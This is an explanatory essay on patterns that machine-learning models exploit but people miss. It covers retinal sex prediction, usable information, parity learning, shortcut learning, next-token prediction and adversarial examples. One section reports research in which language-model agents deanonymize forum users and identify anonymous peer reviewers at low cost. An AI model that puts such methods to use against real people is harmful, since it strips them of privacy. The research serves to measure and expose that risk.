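# Patterns that machine-learning models use and people do not notice, and how to audit them

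## What it means for a pattern to go unnoticed

In *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021) trained a neural network to tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, the light-sensitive tissue at the back of the eye. The network classified 86.5% of its test images correctly, even though eye doctors knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas.

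Similar cases occur in ordinary photographs, text and other medical scans. A machine-learning model is a program whose output depends on a large set of adjustable numbers. Training adjusts those numbers until the program predicts well, and the model can come to use anything in the data that helps prediction, including things that nobody has seen, searched for or described. This makes the model hard to vouch for, because a good test score does not show what it relies on.

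A regularity, or pattern, is a dependence in data that lets some observer predict one part of the data from another better than chance. A feature is a quantity that a model can compute from an input and use for prediction, such as the average redness of a photograph or any weighted sum of its pixels. Predictive training means adjusting a model to lower its error in predicting either labels that people supply, such as a patient's sex, or held-back parts of the data itself, such as the next word of a text. Training on held-back data is called self-supervised or unsupervised learning. Both kinds of training usually use gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates which small change to each of the model's adjustable numbers would lower the error, then makes all those changes at once.

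A trained model turns each input into a list of internal numbers, called its representation of that input. A representation can contain a fact in a form that the next stage of processing cannot extract. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) gives the example of a representation that encodes a label in a highly nonlinear way, so a simple predictor cannot extract the label even though all of it is there.

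Researchers often grade a classifier by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random positive case above a random negative one; 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The retina network had an AUC of 0.93. *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2017) reports 0.97 for an earlier network trained on about ten times as many images. Such scores hold for data like the test data, but they may not hold after a distribution shift, which is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it is used on. Korot and colleagues encountered such a shift when they tested their network at Moorfields Eye Hospital, which had a different camera and many more diseased eyes. The network's accuracy fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. It was still 85.4% in eyes with a healthy fovea, the spot of sharpest vision,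 but only 69.4% in eyes with foveal disease, so the disease probably caused more of the drop than the camera did.

### Patterns and observers

In *Real Patterns*, the philosopher Dennett (1991) argued that a pattern is really there in the data if it can be used to describe the data in fewer bits than listing them point by point. He illustrated this with six frames of 900 dots each. The same program printed them all, alternating ten black dots with ten white along each of ten rows of ninety, which gives five black bars. He added random noise to the printing, from almost none in one frame to enough in another to hide the bars completely. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. Sending the rule for the bars plus a list of exceptions takes fewer, provided the exceptions are few. An efficient list of exceptions takes about 73 bits if one dot in a hundred is wrong, about 730 if a quarter are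 wrong, and the full 900 if half are wrong. In Dennett's noisiest frame, half the dots are wrong, so it looks like pure static and the rule for the bars doesn't help describe it.

Dennett's criterion is that a pattern exists in some data if there is a description of the data shorter than the dot-by-dot listing, "whether or not anyone can concoct it". Giving each frame a name and sending only the name would not get around this, because a system that covered every possible frame of 900 dots would need names up to 900 bits long. The criterion gives human eyesight no special standing. If the bars in a frame were converted to hexadecimal digits, a reader would struggle to tell them from random ones. Creatures with other senses or interests might see patterns that people miss, and those patterns would have existed before anyone noticed them.

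The criterion is generous, perhaps too generous here, because it can count patterns that are of no use to any likely observer. For example, a pseudorandom number generator is a short program that stretches a secret starting number, the seed, into a long stream of random-looking digits. Dennett points out that the program is a short description of the stream, so by his test the stream is full of pattern. Yet if the generator is good, someone without the seed has no practical way to predict the next digit.

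Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, put the observer into the mathematics. Their motivating case is a pile of intercepted messages in cipher. By the standard theory of information, due to Claude Shannon, the messages say a great deal about the enemy's plans, since unlimited computing power could decode them. To an interceptor who cannot break the cipher they are worth nothing. So Xu and colleagues describe an observer by a set V of prediction rules that the observer is able to apply. Let H_V(Y | X) be the lowest average surprise that any rule in V achieves when it predicts Y from X, where an outcome to which the rule gave probability p counts as −log₂ p bits of surprise. Let H_V(Y | ∅) be the same thing without sight of X. The usable information is the difference:

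I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | ∅) − H_V(Y | X)

In the retina case, X is the photograph and Y is the patient's sex. With equal numbers of men and women, H_V(Y | ∅) is 1 bit. From the same photograph, a perfect classifier gets 1 bit of usable information and a doctor who can only guess gets 0. People miss a pattern that a model uses when the usable information is near zero for the rules available to people and well above zero for the rules available to the model.

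If V contains every possible rule, the formula reduces to Shannon's measure, which is why *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls usable information an "observer-relative generalization of Shannon information". Unlike Shannon information, usable information about Y can increase when X is processed. For example, decryption makes unreadable text readable, and the early layers of a network turn raw pixels into quantities from which a simple rule can predict the label. Comparisons with people are limited because nobody can write down V for a human being. Experiments measure only how people perform during the test, so they give a lower bound on people's usable information and leave open what people could do with practice or better tools.

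Usable information concerns one chosen target. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, ask how much structure a whole body of data holds for an observer with limited computing time. Take every program P that can assign probabilities to the data, and draw samples, within T steps. Among these, find the program P* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

|P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

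The first term is the length of the program in bits. The second is the average number of additional bits needed to specify the data given the program. Finzi and colleagues call the length of P* the epiplexity of the data, and the remainder its time-bounded entropy, the part that looks random to this observer. Coin flips have almost no epiplexity and a lot of entropy, while a string of alternating zeros and ones has very little of either.

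Finzi and colleagues prove that a pseudorandom stream of n binary digits has nearly n bits of entropy and almost no epiplexity for any observer whose running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the data's length. The stream therefore counts as noise, which it did not under Dennett's test.

A limit on computation can also create structure. In Conway's Game of Life, cells on a grid switch on and off by a few fixed rules. An observer with unlimited computing power would just run the rules, but a limited one does better to learn the moving shapes that emerge and how they behave when they meet. The limited observer therefore acquires categories that appear nowhere in the rules. In practice, Finzi and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run, roughly as the area between the model's error curve and its final error level. They caution that the measure does not guarantee usefulness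 on any particular task. It is also a single total, so it does not show what the structure is.

### The parity of ten pixels

Suppose each pixel in a 30-by-30 image is black or white at random, and the image is labeled "odd" if an odd number of ten fixed, scattered pixels are black, and "even" otherwise. Seeing only some of the ten, even nine, gives an observer no information about the label, because the remaining pixels are as likely to make the total odd as even. Seeing all ten determines the label, which is one bit of information.

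As Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) point out in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, a guess that gets all but one of the positions right agrees with the label exactly half the time, the same as a guess that gets none right. Agreement with the label therefore doesn't show when a guess is close. The whole difficulty lies in searching the roughly 9 × 10²² ways to choose ten positions out of 900, because 100 labelled images are almost certainly enough to identify the right one. Each wrong choice has an even chance of matching each label, so the chance that any wrong choice matches all 100 is below one in ten million.

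People looking at these images would see static, although human vision does pick up some parities. *Visual processing of informative multipoint correlations arises primarily in V2* (Yu, Schmid and Victor, 2015) reports that people can easily see the structure in a texture if every two-by-two block of squares contains an even number of white ones, but that rules of the same kind over four squares in certain other layouts do not stand out. The difference seems to come from the statistics of natural scenes. In *Variance predicts salience in central sensory processing* (Hermundstad, Briguglio and colleagues, 2014), four people each completed 47,520 trials in which they saw a texture for 120 milliseconds and had to find the patch that differed from its surroundings. Their sensitivity to the various local correlations followed the same order as the variability of those correlations in photographs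 of natural scenes. In natural images, simpler statistics already predict the correlations in the layouts that people miss. The visual system is even less likely to detect a parity over ten scattered pixels.

Networks also struggle, for a different reason. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, trained a network large enough to compute any parity of its inputs on parities of randomly chosen subsets. At around 30 inputs, it made no progress beyond chance in any reasonable time. They argue that gradient descent can work only if the gradient, the list of suggested small changes, depends on which target is the true one. For N candidate targets with no correlation between them, they prove that the variance of the gradient across targets is at most G²/N, where G bounds how strongly the network's output responds to its adjustable numbers. In the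 ten-pixel example, N is 9 × 10²², so the gradient is practically the same whichever ten pixels hold the answer. The bound applies to every architecture, so making the network deeper or wider does not solve the problem.

Barak and colleagues got every type of network they tried to learn small parities, with up to 30 inputs and up to four relevant ones, in at least some runs. Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then improved abruptly, but the analysis shows that the weights were already moving towards the solution while the error was flat. Larger parities are much harder. In a standard model of learning from noisy averages, the number of queries grows as n^k for k relevant inputs out of n, and for 10 relevant inputs out of 900, n^k is a thirty-digit number. *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* (2026) still uses parities as the standard example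 of a target that gradient descent cannot learn in a feasible number of steps.

This limit applies to a training method under particular conditions. Gaussian elimination, a textbook method for solving linear equations, recovers a noise-free parity quickly. According to *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* (2020), the right algorithm could even reconstruct the parity from the gradients. Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, prove that a small transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns a parity in a single gradient step if the training also supplies the parities of intermediate groups of inputs. Uneven data also helps, because some imbalanced inputs reveal which positions matter, as *Data Shifts Hurt CoT* (2025) notes. If black pixels are slightly more common than white, for instance,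 each of the ten relevant pixels correlates faintly with the label and the other 890 do not. Real data is rarely as even as coin flips, so the pure parity is a worst case. It still establishes that models have blind spots, which come from the training method and the data, much as the eye's come from natural scenes.

### Four ways of going unnoticed

Usable information can be near zero for people for quite different reasons, and what would put it right differs too.

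Some signals go unnoticed because their contrast is too faint or their detail too fine for people to perceive without an instrument that amplifies them. Korot and colleagues ran their network on 714 photographs that had failed the study's check for readable quality, and it was still right 77.0% of the time. They attributed this to slight differences in brightness between pixels, which people probably cannot see. That explanation is a conjecture, since the result shows only that some signal survives in photographs that experts would discard. Image classifiers do respond to signals this small, since pixel changes that people cannot see can change a classifier's answer.

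Other patterns are visible, but nobody has looked for them. Specialists search for what their training and theories tell them to expect, and *Unbiased identification of novel subclinical imaging biomarkers using unsupervised deep learning* names "current dogmas" as one reason they miss markers in medical images. If people can use a pattern once someone tells them what to look at, their senses were not the obstacle. In *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, for example, Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues trained 26 ophthalmologists, who went from chance to well above it at telling sex from the retina. The ten-pixel parity is also this kind of pattern, because anyone with a list of the positions can count the black pixels and give the label.

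Pointing to a pattern fails when it consists of many cues that are each nearly uninformative. Suppose 10,000 independent cues each favor the right answer 51% of the time. A majority vote over all of them is right about 98% of the time, but no person can tally them by eye. Korot and colleagues suspect that the retina contains a pattern like this. They cite an earlier study that reached an AUC of 0.78 using a few features people had already identified, such as the angles of blood vessels. Their own network reached 0.93, though it also had far more data, with 173,819 images against the earlier study's 111. It can also be hard to tell whether people miss cues because each one predicts little or because each one is hard to see. Buckner (2020), in *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction*, considers image features that networks use and people do not recognize, and leaves open whether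 the cause is limited acuity or an inability to grasp something spread across the whole picture.

Finally, people may be able to use a pattern they have no name for. Viewers in the texture experiments could pick out a four-pixel parity in about a tenth of a second, though everyday language has no word for it and the researchers write it as α. People show this kind of knowledge in what they do but don't report it, so a list of the cues that experts say they use will omit it. Buckner connects this gap in vocabulary to a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, who defined "grue" as green before some date and blue after it, and found no reason to prefer "green" for predictions except that the word is entrenched in our habits. People have named the properties they have found worth tracking so far, and these may not include a given machine concept, meaning a property that a model computes and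 uses.

One model can use several of these kinds of pattern at once. In the retina work, the model's success on unreadable photographs suggests that it uses faint signals, and the ophthalmologists' improvement suggests that it also uses neglected ones. The AUC of 0.93 does not measure how much each contributes.

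## Why training for prediction finds what people miss

The retina network picked up signs of a patient's sex that eye doctors had not noticed, although nothing in its training told it to look for hidden signs. Training lowered the network's error, and every cue that helped to lower it counted. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, write this down for a classifier that chooses between two labels, y = +1 and y = −1. The classifier multiplies each feature f(x) of an input x by a weight w_f, adds up the results along with a constant b, and answers with the sign of the total. The simplest loss, meaning the quantity that training lowers, is

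L = −E[y · (b + Σ w_f · f(x))]

where E is the average over the data. Differentiating L with respect to one weight gives −E[y · f(x)]. A step of gradient descent therefore changes that weight in proportion to E[y · f(x)], the feature's average agreement with the label, which Ilyas and colleagues call its usefulness. No other property of the feature enters the calculation, provided that all features are on the same scale. If a dog's ears and a faint imbalance in the brightness of scattered pixels are equally useful, their weights grow equally fast.

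The losses engineers use in practice are more complicated. For example, as a model gets more of its training examples right, training pushes it less to learn new features, so the features it learns early can keep it from learning others. But these losses also contain no term for whether a person could see a cue or put it into words. Anyone who wants a model to avoid cues that people cannot perceive has to add such a term or change the data.

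### Adding up weak cues

Suppose an input contains 1,000 independent cues, and each points to the correct one of two answers 52% of the time. On average, 520 cues point to the correct answer, with a standard deviation of √(1,000 × 0.52 × 0.48) ≈ 15.8. A majority vote fails only when fewer than 500 cues point to the correct answer. Since 500 is 1.27 standard deviations below the average, the vote is right about 90% of the time.

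A person watching just one of these cues would find it nearly worthless. Over n cases, the success rate of pure guessing varies around 50% with a standard deviation of 0.5/√n. An advantage of two percentage points reaches the usual threshold for statistical significance, 1.96 standard deviations, when n is (1.96 × 0.5 / 0.02)² ≈ 2,400. With that many cases, the cue still has only a 50% chance of passing the test. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 4,900 cases.

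A learner that uses all the cues together needs far less data, because it does not have to confirm any one of them. If the weights start at zero, one step of gradient descent on the loss above gives each cue a weight proportional to its measured agreement with the label. After 600 cases, most of those measurements are imprecise, and only about one cue in six would pass a significance test. But the errors in the weights partly cancel, and the weighted vote is already right about 81% of the time on new cases.

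This arithmetic depends heavily on the cues being independent. In real data their errors tend to coincide, as when poor lighting misleads every cue in a photograph at once. If the errors of any two cues have correlation r, then n cues are worth only n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. For 1,000 cues that are each right 52% of the time, the gain shrinks quickly:

| Correlation between cues | Equivalent number of independent cues | Accuracy of a majority vote |
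|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 90% |
| 0.001 | 500 | 81% |
| 0.01 | 91 | 65% |
| 0.1 | 10 | 55% |

If the cues have a correlation of 0.01 with each other, adding more hardly helps, because even an unlimited number is only as informative as 100 independent cues and gives about 66% accuracy.

Training can recover some of this loss because it can give cues different weights. If the shared errors come from lighting, and the photograph's overall brightness indicates the lighting, the model can use brightness to subtract the error. Brightness may then get a large weight, even though someone who checked the cues one at a time would discard it because it does not predict the label by itself.

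### What limits people

In the 1960s, Béla Julesz, a vision researcher at Bell Labs, began generating textures by computer to find out which differences people can see. He classified the textures by their statistics. First-order statistics give the share of black dots, and second-order statistics give how often two dots at a certain distance and direction match. Third-order and higher statistics involve three or more dots at once. Julesz conjectured that people cannot tell two textures apart at a glance if they have the same first- and second-order statistics. Many pairs fitted the conjecture. For these pairs, when he set a patch of one texture inside the other, viewers had to compare the elements one by one to find the border.

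By 1978 Julesz and his colleagues had found counterexamples to the conjecture. One was the two-by-two parity texture described earlier, which has the same statistics as random dots up to the third order but looks obviously different. Julesz eventually replaced the conjecture with a list of local features that people notice without effort, such as the ends of lines and places where lines cross. People could find many of the higher-order patterns they miss at a glance if they had time and a magnifying glass, so the limit is often effort rather than acuity.

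Memory sets a tighter limit. People can hold only about three or four simple objects in visual working memory at once, so nobody can keep a mental tally of 1,000 cues over thousands of cases. Pen and paper help, but only with cues someone has already thought to record.

People get around these limits by looking for a few common causes. *The value of conceptual knowledge* (Davies and Sankar, 2026) gives the example of a farmer who can test only one mixture of two fertilizers. If he knows that both work mainly by supplying nitrogen, one well-chosen trial teaches him about both. Davies and Sankar prove, in a model of an ideal statistical learner, that the value of such knowledge disappears as the amount of data grows without limit. On this account, concepts help a learner with little data, but a network with millions of examples can do without many of them and can then also use regularities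 that fit no concept.

That does not mean there is always something left to find. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, describes a measure called completeness, which compares an economic theory with the best prediction possible from the same inputs:

Completeness = (Err_baseline − Err_model) / (Err_baseline − Err_best)

Here Err_baseline is the error of a naive rule, Err_model is the error of the theory, and Err_best is the lowest achievable error, which researchers often estimate with a flexible machine-learning algorithm. Existing theories are nearly complete at predicting how people value simple lotteries and average rates of cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Liang notes that more data might still reveal something, but in these problems a few concepts seem to capture nearly everything that the measured inputs can predict.

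### Which cues a network comes to use

Often several cues predict the answer equally well, and the training method then affects which of them the model uses. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues joined a handwritten digit to a photograph, always pairing a 0 with a car and a 1 with a truck, so that either half was enough to predict the label. The networks' answers depended entirely on the digit, and replacing the photograph had no effect. Larger networks and combinations of several networks did the same. This preference for the simpler feature is known as simplicity bias. According to *Sometimes less is more* (2026), it can harm a model's performance on new data even when the simpler feature is the less predictive one.

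The newer paper *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* repeats the task, examines the top-ranked components of the trained networks, and finds that the networks generally do process the photograph. Both findings may be true, because a network can compute something that has little effect on its answers. In that case, an auditor who swaps parts of the input would miss features inside the network that might matter after further training.

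In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a cue's predictivity, which is how often it gives the right label, from its availability, which is how easily the model can extract it from the input. They built datasets with two hidden quantities as cues, one right 90% of the time and the other somewhat less often, and spread each across 100 input numbers. They made the less predictive cue more available by scaling up its contribution to the input. To measure the effect, they compared each network's reliance on that cue with that of a statistically optimal classifier.

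Networks often relied on the available cue more than they should have. In one test, the available cue was right 85% of the time and was 64 times as strong in the input as the more accurate cue. Deeper networks were more biased towards the available cue, while linear models showed relatively little bias.

Hermann and colleagues also derive the direction of the bias for a very wide network with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative totals and the total itself otherwise. Such a network relies more on cue 1 than on cue 2 when

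a₁μ₁ > a₂μ₂

where a is a cue's strength in the input and μ rises with its predictivity. For cues that are right 90% and 85% of the time, μ is 1.28 and 1.04. By this formula the worse cue wins once it is about 1.24 times as strong. The derivation relies on several approximations, and the difference between the cues appears only in the ninth derivative of the measure they use, so the formula gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

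The same thing happened with images. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colors both predicted the label. The network relied more on the shape that covered more pixels, even when that shape's color was less predictive. When classifying birds in front of natural backgrounds, the network relied on the background more than its predictive value justified. Shrinking the background or removing its color made the network better at recognizing birds in unexpected places.

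Availability in this sense depends on the numbers that enter the network, so a slight change spread over the whole image can be easy for a network to extract and hard for a person to see. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) finds that the measured availability of a shortcut rises with its correlation with the true label, which makes the two properties hard to separate in practice.

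The amount of training data matters as well. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, apply the kind of two-part sum behind epiplexity to the labels in a dataset. With N examples, the best prediction rule p is the one that minimizes

L(p) + N · D(p)

where L(p) is the length of the rule in bits and D(p) is the number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. A complex rule overtakes a simple one once N exceeds the difference in their description lengths divided by the bits that the complex rule saves on each example. If it takes 20,000 more bits to describe and saves 0.2 bits per example, the switch comes at 100,000 examples.

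Marty and colleagues tested this on networks that had to tell whether a handwritten digit was above or below five. The images also contained colors and small watermarks that helped predict the answer. In one set-up, networks relied on color when they had few examples and on the digit's shape when they had more. In another, they started with shape and later moved to the watermarks, which were more predictive but required memorizing a bank of arbitrary patterns. The predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976. Real networks switched gradually, though, and the theory assumes that each candidate rule uses a separate set of features.

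More data can therefore stop a model from using a crude shortcut and later lead it to use a cue that no person would bother to memorize. Anyone could see the watermarks, but learning which of them went with which answer was laborious.

### Guessing the next word

Language models are the largest case of self-supervised learning. In the main phase of training, a model reads a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. The loss is the model's average surprise at the token that came next, measured in the same way as for usable information. Spelling habits, facts about rare names and the structure of an argument all lower the loss if they help the model assign a higher probability to the right token. *Understanding the Implicit Biases of Design Choices for Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) cites evidence that deep transformers typically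 learn patterns involving few elements before those involving many. Human vision also favors low-order statistics, but a model can continue training on far more text than anyone could read.

*Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same task. Sixty participants made 18,530 guesses at the next token in passages from web pages, seeing the correct answer after each guess. Their average accuracy was 29%. GPT-3, one of the largest language models of its day, reached 56%, and a small model with 125 million adjustable numbers beat every participant. Practice did not help much. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

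Part of the gap arose because the models' vocabulary splits words in ways that are unfamiliar to people. When Shlegeris and colleagues counted only whole words, which were 62% of the tokens, the gap narrowed considerably. They warn that this filter also removes many rare names, which models know better than people do.

A second experiment tested whether people could assign good probabilities. Fifty-four participants saw pairs of tokens, one from the original text and one that a small model had generated, and rated how likely each was to be the real one. People again did worse than small language models. This result is weaker because participants could choose from only 11 probabilities, some found the scoring confusing, and the method heavily penalizes badly calibrated answers.

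People who write better than these early models still predict text worse, because prediction requires weighing every plausible continuation rather than finding one good one. For example, knowing whether a website writes "percent" or "%" helps to predict the next token, even though the choice doesn't affect a reader's understanding.

*The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) objects that the result may reflect the models' greater general knowledge. This objection is fair if the experiment is meant to compare skill with language. But such knowledge is part of what people miss, since knowing which surname usually follows a first name is knowing a regularity in text. The participants could see every letter in these passages, but they lacked a memory of billions of words and a way to turn it into probabilities.

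### Working out who wrote a text

The same training teaches a model how writing varies with the writer. In *Beyond Memorization*, Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) tested whether language models could infer traits such as location, income and sex from real Reddit profiles. A model's first guess was right up to 85% of the time, and its top three guesses included the right answer up to 95% of the time. It did this at about 1/100 of the cost and in 1/240 of the time that people needed. So people could find the cues too, but it took them a lot of effort.

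Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, moved from inferring people's traits to identifying them. They took 338 users of the forum Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, and removed names, links and other direct identifiers. A language-model agent with web search then identified 67% of the users, and 90% of its identifications were correct. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

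In a larger test, Lermen and colleagues matched 987 LinkedIn profiles to accounts among about 89,000 on Hacker News. Their system summarized each person's posts, searched for similar profiles and had a model reason about the best candidates. When set so that 99% of its matches were right, it found the accounts for 45.1% of the LinkedIn profiles, compared with 0.1% for an older method based on lists of attributes. These figures probably overstate the risk to careful users, since people who link their own accounts may not have tried to stay anonymous.

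A person's opinions about films can identify them when enough are combined, even if each one reveals little. Lermen and colleagues split each Reddit user's comments into two profiles and used only the films mentioned and the opinions about them. At 90% precision, the system matched 3.1% of users whose profiles had one film in common, and 48.1% of those with ten or more. Lermen and colleagues say that their models use signals a skilled investigator would recognize, and that the main change is in cost.

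In *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) gave models a single text and asked who wrote it, without web access or a list of candidates. One test used 15,136 anonymous peer reviews from ICML 2020, a machine-learning conference. Neither the reviews nor the reviewers' names had ever been public, so the models could not have memorized the answers. Claude Fable 5.2 named the right reviewer for 55% of the reviews, compared with 5.4% for the open-weight model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

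Some cues are obvious, such as reviewers citing their own work. In a separate set of 1,559 published reviews, 106 contained such citations, and Fable 5.2 identified the reviewer in 80% of these, compared with 17% of the rest. Subject matter also helps, but does not explain everything. For 34 recent papers, Desai and colleagues gave Claude Opus 5.5 only keywords about the topic and asked for two researchers who worked on it. It named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, this rose to 53%, and with the full text, to 76%.

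Wording seems to matter a great deal in some kinds of text. Desai and colleagues had an AI model rewrite texts to disguise the author's style while keeping the content. On a set of private peer reviews, accuracy dropped from about 41% to about 15%, which suggests that most of the correct answers had depended on how the reviewer wrote. The rewriting may also have blurred some of the content. Accuracy dropped much less on stories, from 18.6% to 15.8% for Gemini 4 Argon.

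When asked to explain their answers, the models pointed to details that readers can check. Fable 5.2 attributed a new short story to Joyce Carol Oates partly because some sentences begin with "For" or leave out their subject. When models had to name the company behind an AI-written text, they cited Claude's spaces around dashes and Gemini's mix of curly and straight quotation marks. Three of the models named the right company for at least 97% of texts from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. These habits are easy to see once pointed out, so they belong with the patterns that nobody had looked for. But a model's explanation may leave out cues that affected its answer. Desai and colleagues found outside support for about 96% of the checkable claims they assessed in explanations of the conference reviews, but that doesn't show that the models based their answers on those claims.

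Success depended strongly on how much of a person's writing the model had probably seen. Fable 5.2 identified who wrote 69% of comments by Reddit users with more than 500 posts in a community over the past year, but only 2% of those by users with none. Longer reasoning helped most with accounts it had rated a little familiar, raising accuracy from 8% to 38%. The main results compare models only with one another, so they do not establish that people cannot perceive the cues. A close colleague might recognize some of the same reviewers, but a person would have to know the writing of thousands of researchers to match the model across the whole conference.

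## Image features that predict but look like noise

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. With images, the alteration, or perturbation, is usually too small to notice. A photograph of a truck still looks like a truck to a person, but the network labels it "car". Essentially all neural networks have this weakness, as Gorton and Lewis note in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025).

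An attacker can find a perturbation using the same gradients as training does. The attacker keeps the model's adjustable numbers fixed and changes the pixels in small steps, each in the direction that most raises the score of a wrong answer. The size of the total change, often measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes, must stay within a limit, ε. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small color photographs in ten classes, consists of 3,072 numbers between 0 and 1. A change of size 0.5, spread evenly, moves each number by 0.009, or a little over two of the 256 brightness levels in a digital photograph. Ilyas and colleagues trained an ordinary network that classified 95.3% of normal test images correctly, but none under attack with ε = 0.5.

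Ilyas and colleagues argue that many adversarial examples arise because the network relies on patterns that really predict the label, and the attack changes those patterns to indicate a different one. Researchers had previously blamed adversarial examples mostly on defects in the models, such as overfitting (learning accidents of the training sample that do not hold for new data), or on the odd geometry of spaces with thousands of dimensions.

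### Useful, robust and non-robust features

Their definitions build on a feature's usefulness, E[y · f(x)], with features scaled to have mean zero and variance one. A feature f is ρ-useful, for some ρ above zero, if E[y · f(x)] ≥ ρ. It is γ-robustly useful, for some γ above zero, if it still agrees with the label after the worst perturbation δ from an allowed set Δ(x):

E[min over δ in Δ(x) of y · f(x + δ)] ≥ γ

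A useful non-robust feature has a ρ clearly above zero but fails the second condition for every γ ≥ 0. It helps classify ordinary images, but an attacker can cancel or reverse its correlation with the label.

For example, suppose trucks and frogs differ by a fixed pattern spread over the whole image, so that each of the 3,072 numbers differs by two brightness levels on average between the two classes. Nobody would see this in a busy photograph, but a network could add up the 3,072 faint cues. To turn the truck pattern into the frog pattern, an attacker would have to shift every number by two levels. That is a change of size 0.43, which is within the limit of 0.5 and far too small to turn a truck's outline into a frog's.

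Ilyas and colleagues also prove, for a simple kind of data, that the most accurate classifier can be vulnerable to small changes in its input. Suppose a classifier uses two independent, normally distributed measurements. The first averages +1 for one class and −1 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second averages +0.05 and −0.05, with a standard deviation of 0.05. Both predict the class equally well. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its mean divided by its variance, which gives weights of 1 and 20 and an average score of 2 for the positive class. Lowering the second measurement by 0.1 reduces that score to zero, while lowering the first by 0.1 reduces it only to 1.9. More data would not fix this, because the classifier is already the most accurate one possible. It is vulnerable because the attacker can change either measurement by 0.1, which in the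 second is the whole difference between the class averages.

The standard defense is adversarial training, which replaces the usual loss with the loss after the worst allowed perturbation:

E[max over δ in Δ(x) of Loss(x + δ, y)]

This penalizes the network for using non-robust features. The resulting network, called a robust model, got 90.8% of normal CIFAR-10 images right and 70.9% under attack with ε = 0.5. It lost about four points of accuracy on normal images, which fits the idea that the discarded features had been useful.

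### Removing the brittle features from the data

If non-robust features cause the vulnerability, a network trained in the ordinary way on data without them should be harder to fool. Ilyas and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the CIFAR-10 training set. For each training image, they took a different, randomly chosen photograph, changed its pixels until a robust model's last internal representation of it nearly matched that of the original image, and gave the result the original image's label. Features that the robust model uses still predict the label in the new set, but anything else left over from the starting photograph does not, because that photograph was chosen at random.

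As a control, they rebuilt the set in the same way from the representations of an ordinary model. They tested all the networks on the same images:

| Training | Normal test images | Attack with ε = 0.25 | Attack with ε = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, original images | 95.3% | 4.5% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial, original images | 90.8% | 82.5% | 70.9% |
| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the robust model | 85.4% | 48.2% | 21.9% |
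| Ordinary, images rebuilt from the ordinary model | 87.7% | 0.8% | 0.0% |

Ordinary training on the images rebuilt from the robust model produced a fairly robust network. The control shows that rebuilding alone does not have this effect. Networks of other designs gave the same results, so the rebuilt images had not simply encoded the first model's weights. The new network was much less robust than the adversarially trained one, partly because the rebuilt images differ from normal photographs. With ε = 0.25, it classified 62.5% of test images rebuilt in the same way correctly, compared with 48.3% of normal ones.

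In the control, the images rebuilt from the ordinary model tend to look like the random photographs they started from, so most of their labels seem wrong to a person. A network trained on them still classified 87.7% of normal images correctly.

### Learning from labels that look wrong

The second experiment isolates the non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a chosen wrong class, and then labeled it with that class. In one version, the wrong class was always the next one in the list, so every dog was labeled "frog" and every cat "deer", although the dogs still looked like dogs. The team then trained a new network from scratch on these images and tested it on normal photographs with their true labels.

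The model got 43.7% right on CIFAR-10, where guessing gives 10%. On larger photographs from ImageNet, grouped into nine broad classes, it got 64.4%. When the team instead chose each wrong class at random, the figures were 63.3% and 87.9%.

Overfitting cannot easily explain this. If the first network's vulnerability came only from accidents of its training sample, the perturbations would exploit those accidents. A second network that learned them would have learned nothing useful for classifying new photographs, and should do no better than chance. With the fixed shift of labels it should do worse, because the training images that show dogs are labeled as frogs. To recognize real frogs, it must have learned something from the perturbations that is also present in photographs of real frogs.

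The new network relied more on these faint signals than on the visible ones. It gave normal test images their true label 43.7% of the time and the shifted label, which training had paired with the visible content, only 16.2% of the time. When the team made the perturbations with a robust model, the result reversed, with 5.8% true labels and 65.5% shifted ones, so perturbing and relabeling alone do not produce the effect. The original result also held on a newly collected test set, where the network got 44% right, so it did not come from tuning to the old test set.

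The account also helps explain why a perturbation made for one network often fools another trained separately. Both learned from similar data, so they are likely to use some of the same brittle features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the shifted-label images. The first network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.
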